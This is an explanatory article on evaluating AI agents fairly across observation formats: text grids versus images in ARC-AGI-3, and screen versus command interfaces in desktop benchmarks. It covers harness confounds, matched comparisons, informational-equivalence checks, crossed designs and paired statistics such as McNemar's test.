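Outside the official tests, developers can choose how to show their agents the board, and the developers of successful agents have made opposite choices. "The Duck", an agent from the research group Tufa Labs, won the Kaggle competition's first milestone prize, which ARC Prize (2026) awarded to the best open-source agent up to the end of June. It runs the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, which plays by writing Python. The model can look at a picture of the board, read it as a text grid or use a tool to zoom in on a region, and it chooses between these options as it plays.

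Tufa Labs credits the Duck's gains to using several formats and to better base models, and found that hand-built tools made it worse. The second- and third-place agents showed the board as pictures to another model, Gemma-4-31B. All three prize-winners used pictures, which suggests that pictures help small open-weight models. However, ARC Prize's account doesn't include a run of the Duck without pictures, so it is unknown how much they helped. The scores were also very low, at 1.21% for the Duck and 0.87% for the runner-up.

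Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that plays without pictures. The harness writes the current board to a text file and adds it to a log of the whole game. Claude Opus 5 searches the log, writes and runs programs, and saves its next moves to another file. The agent completed every level of 25 games and wrote 734 scripts while playing.

Text is especially useful to an agent that can run code, because a program can use the numbers directly but would first have to extract them from a screenshot. Opus 5 didn't need pictures to solve these games when it had code and a complete history. Since its programs could do much of the reading, this result doesn't show that Opus 5 itself reads a text grid better than a picture.

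Strands Agents compare their 99.95% score with the official 30.16% for Opus 5 to show how much a harness adds. The table shows why that difference doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

| Model and harness | Score (%) | Games | Board shown as | Runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, official test | 30.2 | 55 semi-private | Text | No |
| Opus 5, Strands | 99.95 | 25 public | Text | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 | 55 semi-private | Text | No |
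| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9 | 55 semi-private | Text | No |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, the Duck | 1.2 | Fully private | Pictures and text | Yes |

Only the two Astra scores and the official Opus 5 score come from the same set of games. The two Opus 5 scores come from tests that differed in the games, the memory and the use of code. Both tests showed the games as text, so none of the 70-point difference comes from using text instead of images. The Duck's test differed from the others in nearly every way, including a much smaller model and a nine-hour limit on a single graphics card.

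It isn't clear whether the public games are easier or harder than the others. The launch paper describes them as materially easier than the private games, while the current testing policy states that they are harder than the semi-private ones. If the policy is right, the choice of games probably lowered the Strands score.

Anyone can study the public games before building an agent, so high scores on them are hard to interpret. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public set. Banwait's agent scored 63.5% on the public games and 16.53% on the private competition set, although it probably also had less time for each private game.

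The public games are still the best place to test the effect of the format, because they are the only ones with results for each game, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes. Researchers could use them to see whether pictures help on some games and hurt on others, which an average over 55 private games would hide.

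## How to build a matched comparison

A matched comparison keeps the tasks, instructions, actions, feedback, history and scoring the same and changes only the factor under study. Most of the comparisons of people, trained players and language models described so far don't meet this standard. A benchmark of desktop software comes closer, but its results show how even a carefully matched comparison can mislead.

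### Screens and commands

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 tasks, such as adding labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, across 18 desktop applications. Screen agents saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, while command agents used a library of written commands for each application. For each task, both kinds of agent had the same goal and starting state, and the same automatic checks graded the result. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe the outcome instead of the steps, because directions to a particular menu would have helped only the screen agents.

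The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent passed 48.2%, but missing commands put the command agent at a disadvantage. When Zhou and colleagues compared the command library with the automatic checks, they found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. In Audacity, for example, the commands didn't reliably create a label track, so an agent that knew what to do could still fail. After the researchers had the missing commands added, the same command agent passed 69.3% of the tasks.

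The rise of 21.1 points is good evidence about the effect of the missing commands, because the model and tasks stayed the same. It doesn't show that commands are better than screens. The repair used the same checks that graded the tasks, so Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound.

The first ranking also compared different models. The best screen agent used GPT-5.4, and the best command agent used GPT-5.5, which was not tested with screens. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% with screens and 24.3% with the original commands, a difference of 34.8 points. The difference between the two best agents was only 10.9 points, probably because the command agent used the stronger model.

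The choice of tasks and tools also affects the result. In *WeaveBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 did about equally well with screens and commands on the same desktop tasks. On the 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026) that suited both kinds of agent, screen agents did better, even though the command agent could also write programs. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks selected to favour commands.

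### What to keep the same on a grid

The table lists what a comparison of text and images on a grid should keep the same.

| Part of the test | What to keep the same | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Starting positions, chosen before any scores are known | One format gets easier boards |
| Instructions | Rules, goal and any solved examples | Only one prompt explains that the door needs a key |
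| Actions | Names, codes and listed moves | A list of legal moves reveals walls in one condition |
| Replies | Answer format and length limit | The model runs out of space in one condition |
| History | Number of earlier turns, each in the format under test | Old text descriptions help a model that misreads the current picture |
| Feedback and tools | Messages after each move, and access to code | A program reads the numbers for the model |
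| Scoring | Move limit, number of attempts and treatment of invalid replies | Default moves lower one score more than the other |
| Model | Version and reasoning effort | The better score comes from more reasoning |

A matched comparison should change only the observation and the few words that explain it. In the maze and Sokoban experiments by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, the legend (characters or drawn objects), one clause about where the coordinates start, and the board itself were the three parts of the prompt that differed between formats. However, the token limits didn't match on questions that required tracking the player over many moves. The open-weight reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens with text but only 16,384 with images.

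A matched comparison should also include a check that every board can be solved through each interface. A solver program given the correct answers can play every board through the harness, sending its moves in the format the model must use. If it fails on any board, the interface has a fault, such as a missing command or a faulty parser. Zhang, Tan and colleagues did part of this check by running the correct answers through their scoring program, where the answers scored 100%. A similar test of the command library would have exposed its gaps before any agent used it.

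### Checking that two observations carry the same information

Two observations are not informationally equivalent if only one can be reconstructed from the other. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Simon gives the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces could be the front. Anyone who knows which face is in front can produce the drawing, but nobody can tell from the drawing which face that is.

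A program can test equivalence on a grid in four steps:

1. Generate many states, including states from the middle of a game, when the agent may be carrying a key or standing on the goal.
2. Turn each state into text and into an image, exactly as the model will receive them, including any extra lines about inventory or direction.
3. For each format, run a second program that rebuilds the state from the observation alone, without access to the original.
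4. Compare the rebuilt states with the originals.

Write s for the state, O for the program that makes an observation and R for the program that rebuilds the state. The test is passed if

R_text(O_text(s)) = s and R_image(O_image(s)) = s

for every state tested. If the game hides part of the state on purpose, s should include only the part that the player is meant to know.

A quicker way to find problems is to search for two different states that produce the same observation. In Sokoban, for example, if the text always showed the player as @, a player standing on a target would look the same as one standing on plain floor. Zhang, Tan and colleagues avoid this by writing + for a player on a target in the text and drawing a red ring around the player in the pictures.

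Some information lost between text and images is harder to notice. *SEAM* (2025) points out that a standard text notation for chess positions records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board doesn't always show. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a network puzzle in which the drawing marks the start and end points by colour. The text version is a table of numbers that can't show colours, so the prompt has to name the two points.

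The rebuilding program should work from the image after any resizing, since two objects that differ in the original may look identical after the harness shrinks it. The program should also tolerate a little noise, or it could pass a picture in which a key and a door differ only by a shade that no player would notice.

Formats that pass this test can still differ in how easy they are to read. Zhang, Tan and colleagues printed row and column numbers along the edges of their pictures. A program could have worked out these numbers by counting cells, but with them Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy at giving a cell's coordinates rose from 23.3% to 75.4%. Its accuracy with text, which had no such numbers, was 83.3%. The gap between text and pictures of the same boards was therefore 60 points without the printed numbers and about 8 with them.

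A general claim about text and images needs more than one version of each. *SEAM* found that changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the picture upside down changed scores by about 3 points at most. Results on grids can be more sensitive to how the picture is drawn. GPT-6.1's accuracy at locating cells fell to 43.3% on mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, and adding numbers along the edges raised it to 88.8%.

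### Two models and two formats

In this invented example, two models play the same boards in both formats. The table shows the percentage of boards each model solves.

| | Text | Images | Text minus images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| A minus B | 15 | −20 | 35 |

Model A is 15 points ahead with text and 20 points behind with images, so the ranking reverses. The last number in the table is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the format depends on the model:

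interaction = (70 − 30) − (55 − 50) = 35 points

If researchers test A only with text and B only with images, A scores 70% and B scores 50%, so A appears to be 20 points better. But the model and the format have both changed, so the difference could come from either. The researchers would see the same results if both models scored 70% with text and 50% with images, or if the format made no difference and A were 20 points better. Swapping the formats would give A 30% and B 55%, and B would appear to be 25 points better.

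A crossed design, which tests every model in every format, avoids this. Zhang, Tan and colleagues used one, and found a real reversal on mazes played a few moves at a time. InternVL3.5-8B solved 65.8% with text and 8.9% with images, while Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solved 14.2% with text and 32.0% with images. The interaction is 74.7 points. (InternVL reasoned before answering and Qwen didn't, so this is a comparison of two models with their settings.)

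An interaction that reverses the ranking is also stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose one model falls from 50% to 40% and another from 15% to 5%. Both lose 10 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But the first loses a fifth of its successes and the second loses two thirds, so there is an interaction in proportional terms. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, who study such effects in psychology, explain that only interactions that cross over remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. In the invented example, A is ahead with text and behind with images on any such scale, although the figure of 35 applies only to percentage points.

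### Separating a difference from chance

Because the boards are the same in both formats, the results come in pairs. Suppose model A played 100 boards:

| | Solved with images | Not solved with images |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with text | 25 | 45 |
| Not solved with text | 5 | 25 |

This gives 70 boards solved with text and 30 with images, as before. The 50 boards with the same result in both formats don't help to decide which format is better. If the format made no difference, the other 50 should split about evenly, like coin tosses, but they split 45 to 5. McNemar's test turns this into a number:

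z = (45 − 5) / √(45 + 5) = 5.66

A value this far from zero would occur by chance about 1.5 times in 100 million. For small samples, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of the test, because the traditional exact test misses too many real differences.

The size of the difference also needs a margin of error. With b boards solved only with text, c solved only with images and n boards in total, the standard error is

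√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 16) / 100 = 0.058

or 5.8 points, so the 95% interval for the 40-point gap runs from about 29 to 51 points. With separate sets of 100 boards for the two formats, the standard error would be 6.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction free, since it costs no extra runs. It is larger when the same boards are hard in both formats.

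Suppose model B solved 15 boards only with text and 10 only with images. This gives a z of 1, so the difference could easily be chance. A clear effect for A and an unclear one for B don't by themselves show that the effects differ. Researchers can test whether they do by subtracting B's text-image difference from A's on each board and averaging the results. Here the average is 35 points, with a standard error of about 7.7 points if the two models' differences are unrelated from board to board, so the difference between the effects is unlikely to be chance.

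If a model plays 100 boards eight times each, the 800 results are not independent, because a board that is hard once will probably be hard again. *evalci*, a free statistics library (Chandrahas, 2026), accounts for this by resampling whole boards (or questions) with all their attempts. Making many comparisons also produces some false alarms. When Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a knowledge test and corrected for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

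### From performance to ability

These statistics describe what a system did in a test (its performance), but researchers often want to know what it can do (its ability). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that studies of machines should separate the two, as studies of infants and animals already do.

Infants who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float, the infants stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Changing the test doesn't always reveal an ability, though. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He still didn't learn grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability.

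The argument works like this:

1. A system can fail because it lacks an ability or because something in the test stops it from using that ability.
2. The low score alone fits both explanations.
3. Researchers can remove the suspected obstacle, without supplying the ability itself, and test again.
4. If the system now succeeds, it had the ability. If it still fails, a lack of ability becomes more likely, though another obstacle could remain.

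In the invented example, model A solves 30% of the boards with images and 70% with text, so it can plan well enough to solve many of the boards it fails with images. The text score doesn't measure whether A can read the images, which may be the ability that matters to someone who needs an agent for screenshots.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested for such an obstacle by training only the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to report what Sokoban boards contained, leaving its language model unchanged. The full model's success rate with images rose from 5.8% to 20.4% on Sokoban, played a few moves at a time, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on mazes, solved in one reply, although the training included no mazes. The unchanged language model must already have been able to solve many of these boards.

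The same kind of training had a very different result for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy at locating cells in images reached 100%, but its accuracy at predicting the outcome of one move stayed at 20.7%, close to guessing. As with Nim, the failure persisted after the researchers removed a plausible obstacle.

The third step of the argument is the hardest to satisfy, because help with an obstacle can also do part of the task for the model. Spatial-Gym's list of legal moves did so, and interpreting the results therefore required the random player's score. Evidence from inside a model needs similar caution. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network to recover coloured grids from a vision encoder. Their result shows that the encoder held the information, but the rest of the model may have no way to use it.

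Extra conditions can help show where a model fails. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) gave models mathematics problems as text, as images and as text extracted from the images. The models could recover the problems from the images, but did worse when they reasoned directly from the images. On a grid, comparing the extracted text with the true board would separate errors in reading the board from errors in using what was read. *TokenSwap* (2026) added blank white images to text questions, a control that would also have been useful in BALROG. This changed accuracy by at most 1 point, so the mere presence of an image didn't explain the lower scores with real images.

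### The same interface or the best one

A serious objection to giving every system the same interface is that it may suit one system better than another. The comparison can then be unfair, and each system should instead be tested in a way that lets it show its best. Firestone's own principles support this. Psychologists who study how rats and people learn from rewards don't use money as the reward for both, because rats don't value it.

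Firestone also describes a case where giving people and machines identical materials led to a wrong conclusion about the machines. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. The accuracy of image-recognition programs seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the pieces using tests on people. When other researchers chose pieces using tests on the programs, the programs' accuracy dropped sharply too.

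The objection is right about comparisons of what systems can do at their best. It doesn't make the shared interface a mistake, because the two designs answer different questions. For the invented models, the answers are:

| Question | Design | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the format affect model A? | One model, both formats | Yes, text is 40 points better |
| Which model should play from screenshots? | Both models, images only | B, by 20 points |
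| Which model does better in its own best format? | Each model in its best format | A, by 15 points |

Nobody has to choose a single winner from this table. ARC Prize's two harnesses reflect a similar distinction.

When researchers test each system at its best, they should put similar effort into each interface and report how many versions they tried. Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands extensively, but they also tried to help GPT-5.4 use the screen by adding step-by-step instructions to 176 tasks. Its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so not just any extra help would have produced the large gain from repairing the commands.

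Researchers should also choose the best format on one set of boards and measure the score on another. Suppose a model would solve half of all boards in any of ten formats. On 100 boards, its score in each format would vary by chance with a standard error of 5 points. If those errors were independent, its best score would average about 58%. A second model with the same ability, tested in only one format, would average 50% and look 8 points worse.

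People usually do best with a picture of the grid. Firestone suggests placing the limits of machines on people as well as the limits of people on machines, and grids make this easy. Some people could play ARC-AGI-3's games from the rows of numbers that models receive. If they did much worse than people who saw pictures, the format would account for some of the difference between people and models in the official results. If they did almost as well, that explanation would be weaker. Finding out how well a model could play from pictures would still require testing the model.

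### Models that cannot accept images

A model that accepts only text has no image score, and an average over both formats shouldn't count the missing score as zero. Researchers can still rank the model against vision-language models when both play from text.

Comparing a text-only model's score on text with another model's score on images changes both the model and the input format. Spatial-Gym avoided this by also testing a vision-language model from the same family with text. Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran a similar check with questions about the outcome of a single Sokoban move. The text-only Qwen3-8B answered 85.7% correctly when it reasoned first and 22.3% when it didn't. With the same text, the vision-language models Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 81.0% and 22.0%. In this check, reasoning first evidently mattered far more than being able to accept images.

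Another model could describe the pictures in words for the text-only model. The score would then measure the two models together, and a loss could come from a wrong description or a bad move. Replacing the description with exact text from the environment would show how much the describing model's errors lower the score. A game-playing network built for 84-by-84-pixel pictures can't read a text grid, so researchers would have to train a separate network for each format, with the same boards and the same amount of practice. The comparison would then measure how the format affects learning as well as play.
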